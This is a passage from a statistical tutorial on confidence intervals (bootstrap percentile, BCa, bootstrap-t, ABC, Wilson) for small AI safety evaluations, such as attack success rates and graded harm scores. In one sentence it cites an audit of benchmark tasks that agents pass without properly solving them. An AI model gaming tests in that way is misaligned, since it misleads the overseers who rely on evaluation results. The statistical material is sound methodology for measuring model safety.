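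The second shortfall is in the multiplier. If the replicates are roughly normal, their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the estimate, which is 0.866 times the t multiplier of 2.26 for ten items. Multiplying this by the factor from the first shortfall gives 0.82, so the percentile interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval. With normal data, its miss rate on each side is about 4.8%, the figure given earlier for ten items.

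| Items | Bootstrap standard error ÷ usual standard error | Percentile width ÷ t width | Percentile to read instead of the 2.5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.96 | 2.03 |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 2.26 |

The last column gives Hesterberg's remedy, the expanded percentile interval. It uses percentiles further out in the tails, chosen to match the t interval when the replicates are normal. For Example B, the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles give 0.03 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 to 0.35 before the expansion. In his simulations with exponential data, the expanded interval was better than the t interval with seven or more observations. The expansion corrects only the width, so the interval still falls too low too often when scores are skewed.

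The first shortfall persists even in a large total sample if the evaluator resamples within small groups. A British government department that Hesterberg taught wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum. Resampling within strata would have multiplied the standard error by √(1/2), making it about 29% too small, however many strata there were. A safety evaluation with two prompts in each of fifty harm categories would have the same problem if the evaluator resampled within categories.

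Hesterberg says formulas are better suited to small samples and the percentile interval to large ones, the opposite of how many people think of formulas and the bootstrap. With exponential data, the ordinary t interval is more accurate up to 34 observations, and the percentile interval is more accurate beyond that.

### Example A without simulation

Pass-or-fail scores make the bootstrap easy to calculate, and Efron used them as his simplest example. In Example A, one attack in 20 succeeded. Each draw from the data is a success with probability 0.05, so the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and rate 0.05:

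| Successes in the resample | Replicate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 37.7% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 6.0% |
| 4 or more | 0.20 or more | 1.6% |

The 2.5th percentile is 0. The cumulative probability first passes 97.5% at three successes, so the 97.5th percentile is 3/20, or 0.15, and the percentile interval is 0 to 0.15. The bootstrap standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 0.049, the same value as from the shortcut formula.

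The percentile interval stays between 0 and 1, but it is otherwise nearly the same as the normal-theory interval cut off at zero, and both wrongly exclude a true rate of 0.20. The basic interval, −0.05 to 0.10, is much worse. It excludes a rate of 0.12, although a model with that rate would have one success or none in 29% of such tests.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in simulations of pass-or-fail measures, such as the share of relevant texts that a model identifies. With 10 to 250 texts and true rates from 0.5 to 0.95, the Wald and percentile intervals were the least accurate of those compared, and their coverage was sometimes far below 95%. If all 20 attempts fail, every resample contains 20 failures, so the percentile interval contains only 0.

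## How the BCa interval is built and what its theory promises

The percentile interval is correct if, on some scale, the errors of the estimate are symmetric about zero and have the same spread whatever the true value is. Bias in the estimate violates the first condition, and skewed scores violate the second because a model with a higher mean harm usually has more variable scores too. *Better Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Efron, 1987) introduced the BCa interval to address both problems. The BCa interval still takes its limits from the sorted bootstrap replicates, but it replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with ones determined by the bias correction z₀ and the acceleration a.

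Statisticians already had tricks for improving the normal-theory interval, such as taking logarithms first or subtracting an estimated bias. Efron wanted a calculation that would apply such tricks automatically to each new problem.

### The model

As before, θ is the target, θ̂ the estimate and m an increasing function that changes the scale. Write φ for m(θ) and φ̂ for m(θ̂). The BCa model assumes that for some m,

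φ̂ = φ + (1 + aφ)(Z − z₀)

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The factor 1 + aφ is the standard error on the new scale, so a is the rate at which the standard error changes as the target changes. The estimate is centred z₀ standard errors below the target. If z₀ and a are both zero, the percentile interval is already correct.

DiCiccio and Efron illustrate the effect of the acceleration a with a = 0.105. Suppose an analyst moves 1.645 standard errors up from the estimate, which would leave 5% in the upper tail of a normal distribution. The standard error there is 1 + 1.645 × 0.105 = 1.173 times as large as at the estimate, so the analyst has moved only 1.645/1.173 = 1.40 of the new standard errors, which leaves about 8% in the tail. The upper limit therefore has to be further from the estimate to leave 5%.

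The normal-theory interval makes much stronger assumptions than the BCa interval: that θ̂, on its original scale, is normal and unbiased with a constant standard error. *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Efron and Narasimhan, 2021) matches each assumption to a correction. The sorted replicates replace the assumed normal shape, z₀ corrects for bias, and *a* corrects for the changing standard error.

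### From the model to the percentiles

We want a limit that lies above φ with a chosen probability, say 97.5%. Solving the model for φ gives

φ = [φ̂ − (Z − z₀)] / [1 + a(Z − z₀)]

A larger Z means a smaller φ, as long as the standard errors involved are positive. Let Φ(z) be the share of the standard normal distribution below z. Z exceeds −z with probability Φ(z), and whenever it does, φ lies below the value we get by putting −z in place of Z. That value is our limit. With w = z₀ + z, it is

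(φ̂ + w)/(1 − aw) = φ̂ + (1 + aφ̂) × w/(1 − aw)

The right-hand side expresses the limit as a number of standard errors from the estimate, which lets us find it among the replicates. In the bootstrap, φ̂ plays the part of the target, so a replicate is φ̂* = φ̂ + (1 + aφ̂)(Z − z₀). The share of replicates below the limit is then

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

This is the BCa formula. For a 95% interval, the evaluator sets z = −1.96 to find the percentile for the lower limit and z = 1.96 for the upper limit. An increasing function keeps the replicates in the same order, so she can read these percentiles from the original replicates without knowing m.

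z₀ appears twice in the formula because the bias does damage twice. The estimate is off-centre relative to the target, and the replicates are off-centre relative to the estimate in the same direction. In the earlier example of an estimate that is too high by 0.2 standard errors, z₀ is −0.2 and a is 0. The 90% BCa interval, with z = ±1.645, then extends 1.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.44 above, which is the correct interval and the reverse of what the percentile interval does.

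The acceleration, a, appears in the denominator. When a is positive, the denominator is below 1 for the upper limit, which moves that limit outward, and above 1 for the lower limit, which moves it inward. Both limits therefore move up, and the upper one moves further.

### Estimating the two numbers

According to the model, φ̂ is below φ whenever Z is below z₀, which happens with probability Φ(z₀). The bootstrap version of that probability is the share of replicates below the estimate, so

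z₀ = Φ⁻¹( share of replicates below θ̂ )

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a point on the normal scale. If exactly half the replicates fall below the estimate, z₀ is 0. For the law-school correlation, 433 of 1,000 replicates did, which gives a z₀ of −0.17 and moves the interval down, as it should. (Replicates exactly equal to the estimate need a convention, which matters a great deal for pass-or-fail scores.)

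The acceleration does not come from the replicates. The usual estimate uses the jackknife, which recomputes the score n times, leaving out a different item each time. Let θ̂₍ᵢ₎ be the score without item i and θ̂₍·₎ the average of these n scores. Then

Uᵢ = (n − 1)(θ̂₍·₎ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎)

a = ΣUᵢ³ / [ 6 (ΣUᵢ²)^(3/2) ]

Uᵢ measures how strongly item i pulls the score upwards. For a mean, Uᵢ = sᵢ − s̄ and a = γ/(6√n), where γ is the skewness of the scores. Skewness matters because it links the mean to the spread.

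The order of subtraction determines the sign of *a*. The slides by Efron and Narasimhan show the opposite order, which would give the wrong sign. For Example B, BCa would then use the 1.3rd and 96.4th percentiles, moving the interval down when it should move up.

### Example B by hand

Leaving out the response that scored 0.9 lowers the mean from 0.17 to 0.089, while leaving out a zero raises it only to 0.189. The table has the full calculation.

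| Score | How many | Mean of the other nine | U | Contribution to ΣU² | Contribution to ΣU³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.189 | −0.17 | 0.1156 | −0.0197 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.178 | −0.07 | 0.0147 | −0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.13 | 0.0169 | 0.0022 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.73 | 0.5329 | 0.3890 |

The sums are 0.681 and 0.371, so a = 0.371/(6 × 0.681^1.5) = 0.110.

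For z₀, the exact bootstrap distribution gives 0.05 or 0.12, depending on whether one ignores the replicates equal to 0.17 or counts half of them as below it. Theory offers a way to avoid this ambiguity, because for a mean, z₀ equals a, apart from an error that shrinks as fast as 1/n. A mean needs this correction even though it is unbiased, because z₀ concerns the median of the estimates. When scores have a long upper tail, slightly more than half of all samples give a mean below the true one.

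With z₀ = a = 0.110, the lower limit has z₀ + z = −1.85. Dividing by 1 + 0.110 × 1.85 gives −1.54, and adding z₀ gives −1.43, which is the 7.7th percentile of the normal distribution. For the upper limit, z₀ + z = 2.07. Dividing by 1 − 0.110 × 2.07 gives 2.68, and adding z₀ gives 2.79, or the 99.7th percentile. Each of the two numbers supplies part of the change:

| Correction | Percentile for the lower limit | Percentile for the upper limit |
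|---|---|---|
| None (percentile interval) | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| z₀ only | 4.1 | 98.5 |
| a only | 5.3 | 99.4 |
| Both (BCa) | 7.7 | 99.7 |

A simple formula approximates the resulting limits without any resampling. The percentile interval for a mean is roughly s̄ + SE × [z + a(z² − 1)], because the k in the earlier version of this formula is the same quantity as a. BCa replaces z with about z + 2a + az². Adding up the terms gives

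s̄ + SE × [ z + a(1 + 2z²) ]

This interval makes the full correction for skewness, while the percentile interval makes about a third of it. It has the same form as Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted t interval, but with 1.96 in place of the t multiplier. With the bootstrap standard error of 0.0825, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.41.

The approximation drops terms in a², which are not negligible when a is 0.110. We can check it against the exact bootstrap distribution, which gave a percentile interval of 0.04 to 0.35. The 7.7th percentile of that distribution is 0.06 and the 99.7th is 0.45. So BCa raises the upper limit by about 0.1, and the approximation accounts for a little over half of that increase.

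All of this depends on one response. With only the other nine scores, *a* would be 0.050 and the approximate interval would be 0.04 to 0.17. The skewness of n numbers also can't exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), so *a* can't grow to match a very skewed population. For ten scores, *a* can be at most 0.141, but a population with a skewness of 10 would require an *a* of 0.53.

### A problem with a known answer

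DiCiccio and Efron give an example in which BCa's endpoints can be compared with exact ones. They use 20 HIV-positive patients whose CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) were counted before an experimental treatment and again a year later. The correlation between the two counts is 0.723. If the pairs come from a bivariate normal distribution, the exact 90% interval for the correlation is 0.47 to 0.86.

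The other intervals were computed twice, with a parametric bootstrap and with the ordinary bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap draws each resample from a normal distribution fitted to the data. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the 20 patients and assumes nothing about the distribution. ABC and bootstrap-t are alternative methods, explained below.

| 90% interval | Assuming normal data | Assuming no distribution |
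|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.47 to 0.86 | none exists |
| BCa | 0.47 to 0.86 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| ABC | 0.47 to 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.45 to 0.87 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Normal-theory | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.85 |

Under the normal model, BCa matches the exact interval to two decimal places. The normal-theory interval is too high at both ends. Its lower limit is 0.55, but if the true correlation were 0.55, samples of 20 patients would give a correlation above 0.723 about 12% of the time, rather than the 5% expected for a correct limit.

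The right-hand column more closely resembles a safety evaluation, because evaluators rarely have a credible formula for the distribution of harm scores. BCa still improves on the normal-theory interval there, but by less. DiCiccio and Efron caution that in some nonparametric problems (those that assume no distribution) the small-sample advantages of the bootstrap have been "less striking" than in parametric ones.

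Efron (2003), in *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap*, gives a similar example with 15 pairs of normal data and a correlation of 0.562. The exact 90% interval is 0.155 to 0.790, and parametric ABC is very close, at 0.158 to 0.788. Nonparametric ABC gives 0.188 to 0.775, which is a little short at both ends. Efron calls this shortness typical and compares it to dividing by n instead of n − 1 in a variance, a kind of error that BCa does not try to correct. The nonparametric interval is still much closer to the exact one than the normal-theory interval, 0.271 to 0.830.

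### Second-order accuracy

The miss rate of the normal-theory interval's upper limit differs from 2.5% by an amount that shrinks only like 1/√n, which statisticians call first-order accuracy. For BCa the error shrinks like 1/n, which is second-order accuracy. Four times as many items therefore cut the BCa error to a quarter, but the normal-theory error only to a half. BCa's lower limit is also second-order accurate.

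For a mean, the algebra shows where the gain comes from. If an evaluator knew the distribution of (s̄ − μ)/SE, she could compute an ideal limit with exactly the right miss rate. DiCiccio and Efron expand this ideal limit in powers of 1/√n. For a mean, the expansion begins

s̄ + SE × [ z + a(1 + 2z²) ]

and what it leaves out is of order SE/n. The normal-theory limit stops at z, so it lacks the term a(1 + 2z²), which shrinks only like 1/√n because a does. BCa includes that term. It has to use an estimate of a, but the error in the estimate is of order 1/n, so it does no more harm than the terms already left out.

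Efron had conjectured this result for a wide range of problems, and Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, confirmed it for many of them. He analysed seven bootstrap methods in one framework and found BCa and bootstrap-t the most promising, while some of the others had serious coverage errors. In *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals*, Hall interprets resampling as an indirect way to estimate the first term of an Edgeworth expansion, a series that corrects the normal distribution for skewness and then for finer features of shape. The evaluator therefore gets the skewness correction without deriving the series.

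BCa improves on the normal-theory interval in the accuracy of each tail separately. The normal-theory interval's two-sided coverage already has an error of order 1/n, because too many misses on one side are largely offset by too few on the other. Someone who checks only overall coverage could therefore conclude that BCa offers no improvement. Efron calls overall coverage the worst definition of accuracy, because a two-sided interval is meant to be right in both directions.

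Besides correct coverage in each tail, DiCiccio and Efron want an interval's limits to be close to the ideal ones in each sample, a property they call correctness. They show why coverage is not enough with the example of a t interval computed from only the first 15 of 30 normal observations, which has perfect coverage but wastes half the data. BCa also has the correctness property to second order.

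An interval's length also has to be stable. Efron compares two faulty versions of a 90% t interval with 10 degrees of freedom. One is always 10% too short, and the other is equally likely to be a third too short or 50% too long. Both contain the target about 86% of the time, but an interval of the second type is always substantially misleading.

### Changes of scale

BCa intervals agree across scales, as percentile intervals do and normal-theory intervals do not. Neither z₀ nor a changes with the scale.

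The documentation for bcaboot, an R package that computes BCa intervals, includes an example in which the scale matters a lot. The target is the ratio of two variances, which can be analyzed exactly if the data are normal. The estimated ratio is 1, from variance estimates with 10 and 42 degrees of freedom.

| 95% interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.42 | 3.25 |
| BCa | 0.41 | 3.14 |
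| Normal-theory | −0.05 | 2.05 |

A ratio of variances can't be negative, and the normal-theory upper limit is too low by more than a third. BCa gives nearly the right limits without requiring the analyst to know that ratios behave better on a log scale. This example is also parametric, which is the setting where BCa performs best.

### How many replicates

A BCa limit can lie far out in the tail, where there are few replicates. With DiCiccio and Efron's 2,000 replicates, about 50 lie above the 97.5th percentile, but only about five lie above the 99.7th percentile that Example B needs. To meet Hesterberg's standard for simulation error, a percentile interval needs 15,000 replicates, while Example B's limit needs about 145,000. That is still a small calculation for the mean of ten scores. NIST's *bootBCa manual* advises against BCa when a generous number of replicates isn't feasible.

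BCa results can vary noticeably between runs. DiCiccio and Efron also used the CD4 data to estimate the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which measures how much the patients vary along the direction of greatest spread. In a comment on their article, Canty, Davison and Hinkley repeated the nonparametric calculation. The upper limit of the 90% BCa interval was 2.64 with 999 replicates and 2.52 with 2,499. For the upper limit with 999 replicates, BCa used the 990th sorted replicate, whereas the percentile interval would use the 950th.

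z₀ is also noisy, because it comes from a simulated share. Efron and Narasimhan estimate how well ten measurements predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients, using adjusted R², the share of the variation that a regression explains. The estimate is 0.507, but only 37.2% of their 2,000 replicates fall below it, so z₀ is −0.327. Its simulation error is about 0.027. The acceleration is nearly zero, so almost all of the correction comes from z₀, which moves the interval from 0.443–0.570 to 0.424–0.560.

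We can estimate the simulation error in the BCa limits without new resampling by splitting the 2,000 replicates at random into ten groups of 200, recomputing the limits with each group left out in turn, and measuring how much they vary. In the variance-ratio example, with 16,000 replicates, the simulation error was 0.008 for the lower limit and 0.096 for the upper limit, which came from the 99.6th percentile of the replicates.

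### Bootstrap-t, ABC and calibration

**Bootstrap-t.** This method builds its own version of Student's t table from the data. For each resample, the evaluator computes the mean s̄* and its standard error SE*, and from these

t* = (s̄* − s̄)/SE*

She then uses the percentiles of t* in place of ±1.96, so the interval runs from s̄ − SE × t*₉₇.₅ to s̄ − SE × t*₂.₅. The lower percentile sets the upper endpoint because, when a sample's mean is too low, the interval has to extend upward to reach the true mean. For the CD4 correlation under the normal model, the 5th and 95th percentiles were −1.38 and 2.62, far from the symmetric ±1.645.

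Bootstrap-t is also second-order accurate, and many people find it easier to understand than BCa. But it needs a reliable standard error for every resample, and its results depend on the choice of scale. It can also produce very long intervals, which Owen traces to resamples that omit the extreme scores, making SE* tiny and t* very large. If all the scores in a resample are equal, SE* is zero and t* can be infinite. With ten distinct scores, this happens once in a billion resamples, but ties make it much more likely. Owen found infinitely long intervals for samples of 19 small counts. In Example A, 36% of resamples contain no successful attack, so the upper limit of the bootstrap-t interval is infinite.

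DiCiccio and Efron's rule of thumb is that BCa intervals are, if anything, too close to the normal-theory interval, while bootstrap-t intervals can be too far from it. As a compromise, Owen proposes giving each score a random weight that can be very small but is never zero. These weights keep t* finite unless all the original scores are equal, and they preserve second-order accuracy.

**ABC.** The name stands for approximate bootstrap confidence interval. ABC replaces the resampling in BCa with formulas, so two people with the same data always get the same answer. In general it needs five numbers: the estimate, its standard error, z₀, a, and a measure of how nonlinear the statistic is. A mean is linear and has z₀ = a, so the limits reduce to

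s̄ + SE × w/(1 − aw)², where w = a + z

For Example B this gives 0.06 to 0.46, almost the same as reading the exact bootstrap distribution.

The formulas also work for counts of rare independent events, which are usually modeled as Poisson. After seven events, the exact 90% interval for the expected number is 3.57 to 12.58, counting half the probability of exactly seven. ABC gives 3.54 to 12.67, which is closer to it than the normal-theory interval of 2.65 to 11.35. ABC is less suitable for statistics that change abruptly with small changes in the data. DiCiccio and Efron concede that it might have looked worse had they tested it on less smooth statistics than correlations and eigenvalues.

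Calibration measures how far an existing interval's coverage falls short and adjusts its nominal level to compensate. The evaluator treats her data as the population, draws many resamples, computes the interval from each, and counts how often it contains the original estimate. If the nominal 95% intervals contain the estimate only 90% of the time, she looks for a higher nominal level at which they contain it 95% of the time, and uses that level on the real data.

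For the largest eigenvalue, DiCiccio and Efron found that an upper ABC limit needed a nominal level of 99.4% to achieve 95% coverage. Using that level raised the limit from 2.56 to 3.08, much closer to the 3.25 they obtained by assuming normal data. In theory, calibration reduces ABC's one-sided coverage error to order 1/n^1.5. It requires a bootstrap inside a bootstrap, which takes about a thousand times as much computation as ABC alone. Two published comments on their article recommend calibrating the plain percentile interval instead, which is simpler to explain. Like the other methods, calibration cannot account for scores missing from the sample, because its stand-in population contains only observed scores.

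### Why a rate guarantees nothing for 15 items

A rate of 1/n describes how fast an error shrinks as the sample grows, but not how large it is at a given sample size. If the normal-theory error is b/√n and the BCa error is c/n, then at n = 15 the BCa error is smaller only if c is less than about 3.9 times b, which the theory does not guarantee.

In another comment on DiCiccio and Efron, Lee and Young worked out the leading error term of nominal 90% ABC intervals for a mean under four distributions. It ranges from −0.38/n to −25.3/n. The table compares the coverage these terms predict for 15 observations with the coverage Lee and Young found in 1,600 simulated samples.

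| Distribution of the scores | Leading error term | Predicted coverage, n = 15 | Simulated coverage, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.48/n | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Absolute value of a normal | −0.38/n | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Exponential | −1.00/n | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Lognormal | −25.3/n | −79% | 77.8% |

The prediction is good for the first three distributions. For the lognormal distribution, which has a very long upper tail, it is negative, which is impossible. The later terms of the series must be as large as the first, so the first term alone is not a useful approximation. The leading term would fall to one percentage point only with about 2,500 observations. The theory also gives the wrong ranking of the methods for this distribution. The percentile interval's leading term is about half the size of ABC's, but its simulated coverage was 76.5%, slightly lower than ABC's.

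An evaluator can't tell which row of this table applies to her scores, because she doesn't know their distribution. Gleser, another commentator, makes the general objection that although the error eventually becomes small for any fixed distribution, no single sample size is large enough for all of them. Suppose one prompt in 100 draws a severe response. A sample of 15 prompts will include none of them 86% of the time, and then neither z₀ nor a can reflect the long tail. In their reply, DiCiccio and Efron accept that the error doesn't shrink uniformly across distributions. But they argue that requiring a guarantee for every distribution would rule out any approximate interval for a mean, and that BCa only has to be reliably better than the normal-theory interval.

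The theory has a further gap for evaluation data because its proofs rely heavily on a condition that, as Owen explains, excludes scores confined to evenly spaced values. These include pass-or-fail scores, rubric grades, and the harm scores in Example B, which are all multiples of 0.1. Owen concludes that the differences between methods matter most in small samples, where theory helps least, and that nearly fifty years after the bootstrap appeared, statisticians still have to use simulation to choose between them.

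## Pass-or-fail scores, zero counts and harms not yet seen

The proofs behind BCa exclude scores confined to evenly spaced values, which rules out pass-or-fail scores because they have only two values. In Example A, where one of 20 attacks succeeded, every bootstrap replicate is a multiple of 0.05. BCa calculates a precise percentile, such as the 96.0th, but the bootstrap distribution used to look it up rises in a few large steps.

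The acceleration causes no trouble here. For pass-or-fail scores with success rate p̂, the jackknife formula reduces to

a = (1 − 2p̂) / [ 6√(np̂(1 − p̂)) ]

which is 0.154 for Example A. When successes are rare, *a* is close to 1/(6√S), where S is the number of successes. One success therefore gives an *a* of about one sixth whether the red-teamers made 20 attempts or 20,000.

### Replicates equal to the estimate

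The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of replicates below the estimate. In Example A, 35.8% of replicates are 0 and another 37.7% equal the estimate of 0.05. DiCiccio and Efron's formula counts only those strictly below it. The alternative is to count half of the ties as well.

| Replicates counted as below 0.05 | Share | z₀ | Percentiles read | 95% BCa interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly smaller only | 35.8% | −0.36 | 1.9th and 96.0th | 0 to 0.15 |
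| Strictly smaller, plus half the ties | 54.7% | 0.12 | 9.4th and 99.9th | 0 to 0.25 |

So a convention that few evaluators have heard of moves the upper limit on the attack success rate by ten percentage points.

When computing z₀, it is better to count half of the replicates that equal the estimate. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* shows why with an estimate of 5 and nine replicates, the integers 1 to 9. The replicates are centred on the estimate, so z₀ should be 0, but only four of the nine are below 5. Adding half of the tied replicate makes the proportion 4.5/9, or one half, which gives z₀ = 0.

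In Example A, the strict count makes z₀ negative, which lowers the interval and cancels the upward shift from the acceleration. The result is the same as the percentile interval, and its upper limit of 0.15 again wrongly excludes a true rate of 0.20. The other version's upper limit of 0.25 is about right, because a rate of 0.25 would produce one success or none only 2.4% of the time. Both versions have a lower limit of 0, although a model with a success rate of 0 could not have produced the one success.

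The choice of convention for counting ties outweighs the skewness correction at any sample size. In large samples, a share of about 1/√(2πnp̂(1 − p̂)) of the replicates ties with the estimate. Counting half of them shifts z₀ by about 1/(2√(np̂(1 − p̂))), which is at least three times *a*, and both shrink at the same rate as n grows. The shift moves each limit by about 1/n, the equivalent of one success. This hardly matters with 2,000 attempts, but with 20 it is at least one full step of 0.05.

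### What the software does

BCa is the default method in *bootstrap*, a function in the widely used Python library SciPy, so an evaluator may report a BCa interval without having chosen the method. The source code of recent versions counts half the ties, as MedCalc does. Early versions counted only replicates strictly smaller than the original estimate, so upgrading SciPy can change the interval for the same data.

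The manual by Tibshirani, Leisch and Flater (2014), *Package ‘bootBCa’*, gives indirect evidence that R's boot package counts only replicates strictly below the estimate when it computes z₀. They used boot to compute intervals for the mean of two numbers, 1 and 2. A quarter of the replicates are 1, half are 1.5 and a quarter are 2. The data are symmetric, but boot's BCa interval was 1.0 to 1.5 at every level from 70% to 90%. A strict count produces exactly that result, because only 25% of replicates are below the estimate, which makes z₀ −0.67. Counting half the ties gives a z₀ of 0 and an interval of 1 to 2. Tibshirani, Leisch and Flater attribute the result to BCa itself, which they call erratic when there are few distinct replicates, and recommend simpler intervals that do not correct for bias. That advice is sensible for pass-or-fail scores, but the lopsided interval in this example comes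 from the way ties are counted.

BCa can fail even when the replicates vary. If the score stays the same whichever item is left out, every Uᵢ in the acceleration formula is zero and *a* is 0/0. This happens with the median of Example B, which stays at 0.1 whichever prompt is removed. The bootBCa function then stops with an error.

When all the scores are equal, different programs return different results. SciPy gives a warning and may return limits of NaN ("not a number"). Tibshirani and colleagues report that version 1.3-9 of boot crashed and that an older R package, bootstrap, returned missing values. Their own function skips the bootstrap and returns the estimate as both limits. This zero-width interval is worse than a crash because it looks like a result. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

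### No successes in 20 attempts

If all 20 attacks in Example A had failed, every replicate would be 0, and BCa would be undefined because *a* would be 0/0. The data would still be informative, since at least one attack would probably have succeeded if the model's true attack success rate were high.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

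(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 20 attempts it gives 0.15, slightly above the exact value of 0.139.

The rule is one-sided, so it assigns the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval assigns 2.5% to each limit, which makes its upper limit 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.17 for 20 attempts. The Wilson interval, explained below, gives 0.16.

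| Attempts, all failed | Rule of three | Wilson upper limit | Exact two-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| 20 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| 60 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, red-teamers need about 300 attempts without a single success.

The same calculation works for a perfect record. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's simulated network. The exact interval for its success rate there is 0.735 to 1, which is more useful than the normal-theory interval of 1 to 1.

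These formulas need independent attempts with the same chance of success. Fresh responses to one fixed prompt meet that condition. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) used exact 99% intervals for the probability that a given prompt produces harmful output. They saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits rose sharply. They point out that when harm is very rare, getting a lower limit above zero takes an enormous number of samples.

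### Outcomes missing from the sample

If an outcome has probability q on each item, the probability that it is absent from a sample of n independent items is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it is absent from the sample, it is also absent from every bootstrap resample.

For pass-or-fail scores, an interval that collapses to zero or is undefined when no harm appears can cover the true rate q in at most a share 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of samples of n trials. With a 5% rate and 20 trials, this ceiling is 64%, the same one that limited the normal-theory interval. The table gives the ceiling for other cases.

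| True rate of harm | 20 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

The ceiling applies equally to normal-theory, percentile, bootstrap-t and BCa intervals. Better estimates of z₀ and *a* or more replicates can't raise it. The lowest coverage Arawjo found for BCa on pass-or-fail scores was 16.6%.

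The problem is harder to notice with graded scores. Suppose a model's responses score 0 or 0.05 for harm, equally often, except that one in twenty scores 1. The true mean is about 0.074. In 36% of samples of 20 prompts, no response scores 1, so every score is at most 0.05 and so is every replicate. No percentile of those replicates reaches the true mean, so coverage is again at most 64%.

A typical sample of this kind has ten scores of 0 and ten of 0.05. If the bias correction counts half of the bootstrap means that equal the sample mean as below it, the BCa interval is 0.015 to 0.035. The interval has a reasonable width and the software prints no warning, but the upper limit is less than half the true mean.

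The evaluator can do better by treating the unseen part separately. Suppose she decides before the test that any score above 0.05 counts as severe, and then sees none in 20 prompts. The exact upper limit for the share of severe responses is 0.168. Severe responses score at most 1 and all others at most 0.05, so the mean is at most

0.168 × 1 + 0.832 × 0.05 = 0.21

with 97.5% confidence. This is a much less flattering number than 0.035, and most of it comes from responses that nobody has seen. More prompts would bring it down.

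A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which gives another way to learn about unseen responses. Nazeri and colleagues steer a search towards harmful responses to a prompt and add up the model's own probabilities for the ones they find. The total is a lower limit on the chance of harm from that prompt, and it can be above zero even when ordinary sampling would find no harmful responses. It is not an upper limit, because the search may have missed some.

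### Intervals for a success rate

Several intervals for pass-or-fail scores need no resampling and still have some width after a zero count.

**Wilson.** The normal-theory interval for a proportion, also called the Wald interval, uses the standard error at the observed rate p̂. Wilson's interval instead asks of each candidate rate p whether p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that would apply if p were true. The limits are the two solutions of

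(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n

with z = 1.96. Solving this quadratic equation gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For Example A, the interval is 0.01 to 0.24. After a zero count it runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²).

Anglin explains the formula intuitively by noting that the centre of the interval is the success rate one would get after adding z², or nearly four, imaginary attempts, half of them successful. In Example A this moves the centre from 0.05 to 0.12. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies this by adding two successes and two failures, then applying the Wald formula to the enlarged data. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity, but its lower limit in Example A is slightly negative.

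Some AI evaluation papers already use Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of benchmark tasks that agents pass without properly solving them, uses them because its samples are small and many of its rates are close to zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses them for the share of unsafe responses. If that share is calculated only among answered prompts, n has to be the number of answers, because using the total number of prompts would make the interval too narrow.

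The definition of the rate also matters when some cases get more attempts than others. *Cortex* distinguishes the pooled rate, which divides all successes by all attempts, from the average of the rates for each case. If one attack succeeds once in 18 attempts and another succeeds once in two, the pooled rate is 0.10 and the average rate is 0.28. Wilson's formula applies to the pooled rate and assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, which is doubtful for these two attacks.

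**Clopper-Pearson.** This is the "exact" interval. Its upper limit is the rate at which S or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which S or more successes would. For Example A the upper limit solves

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025

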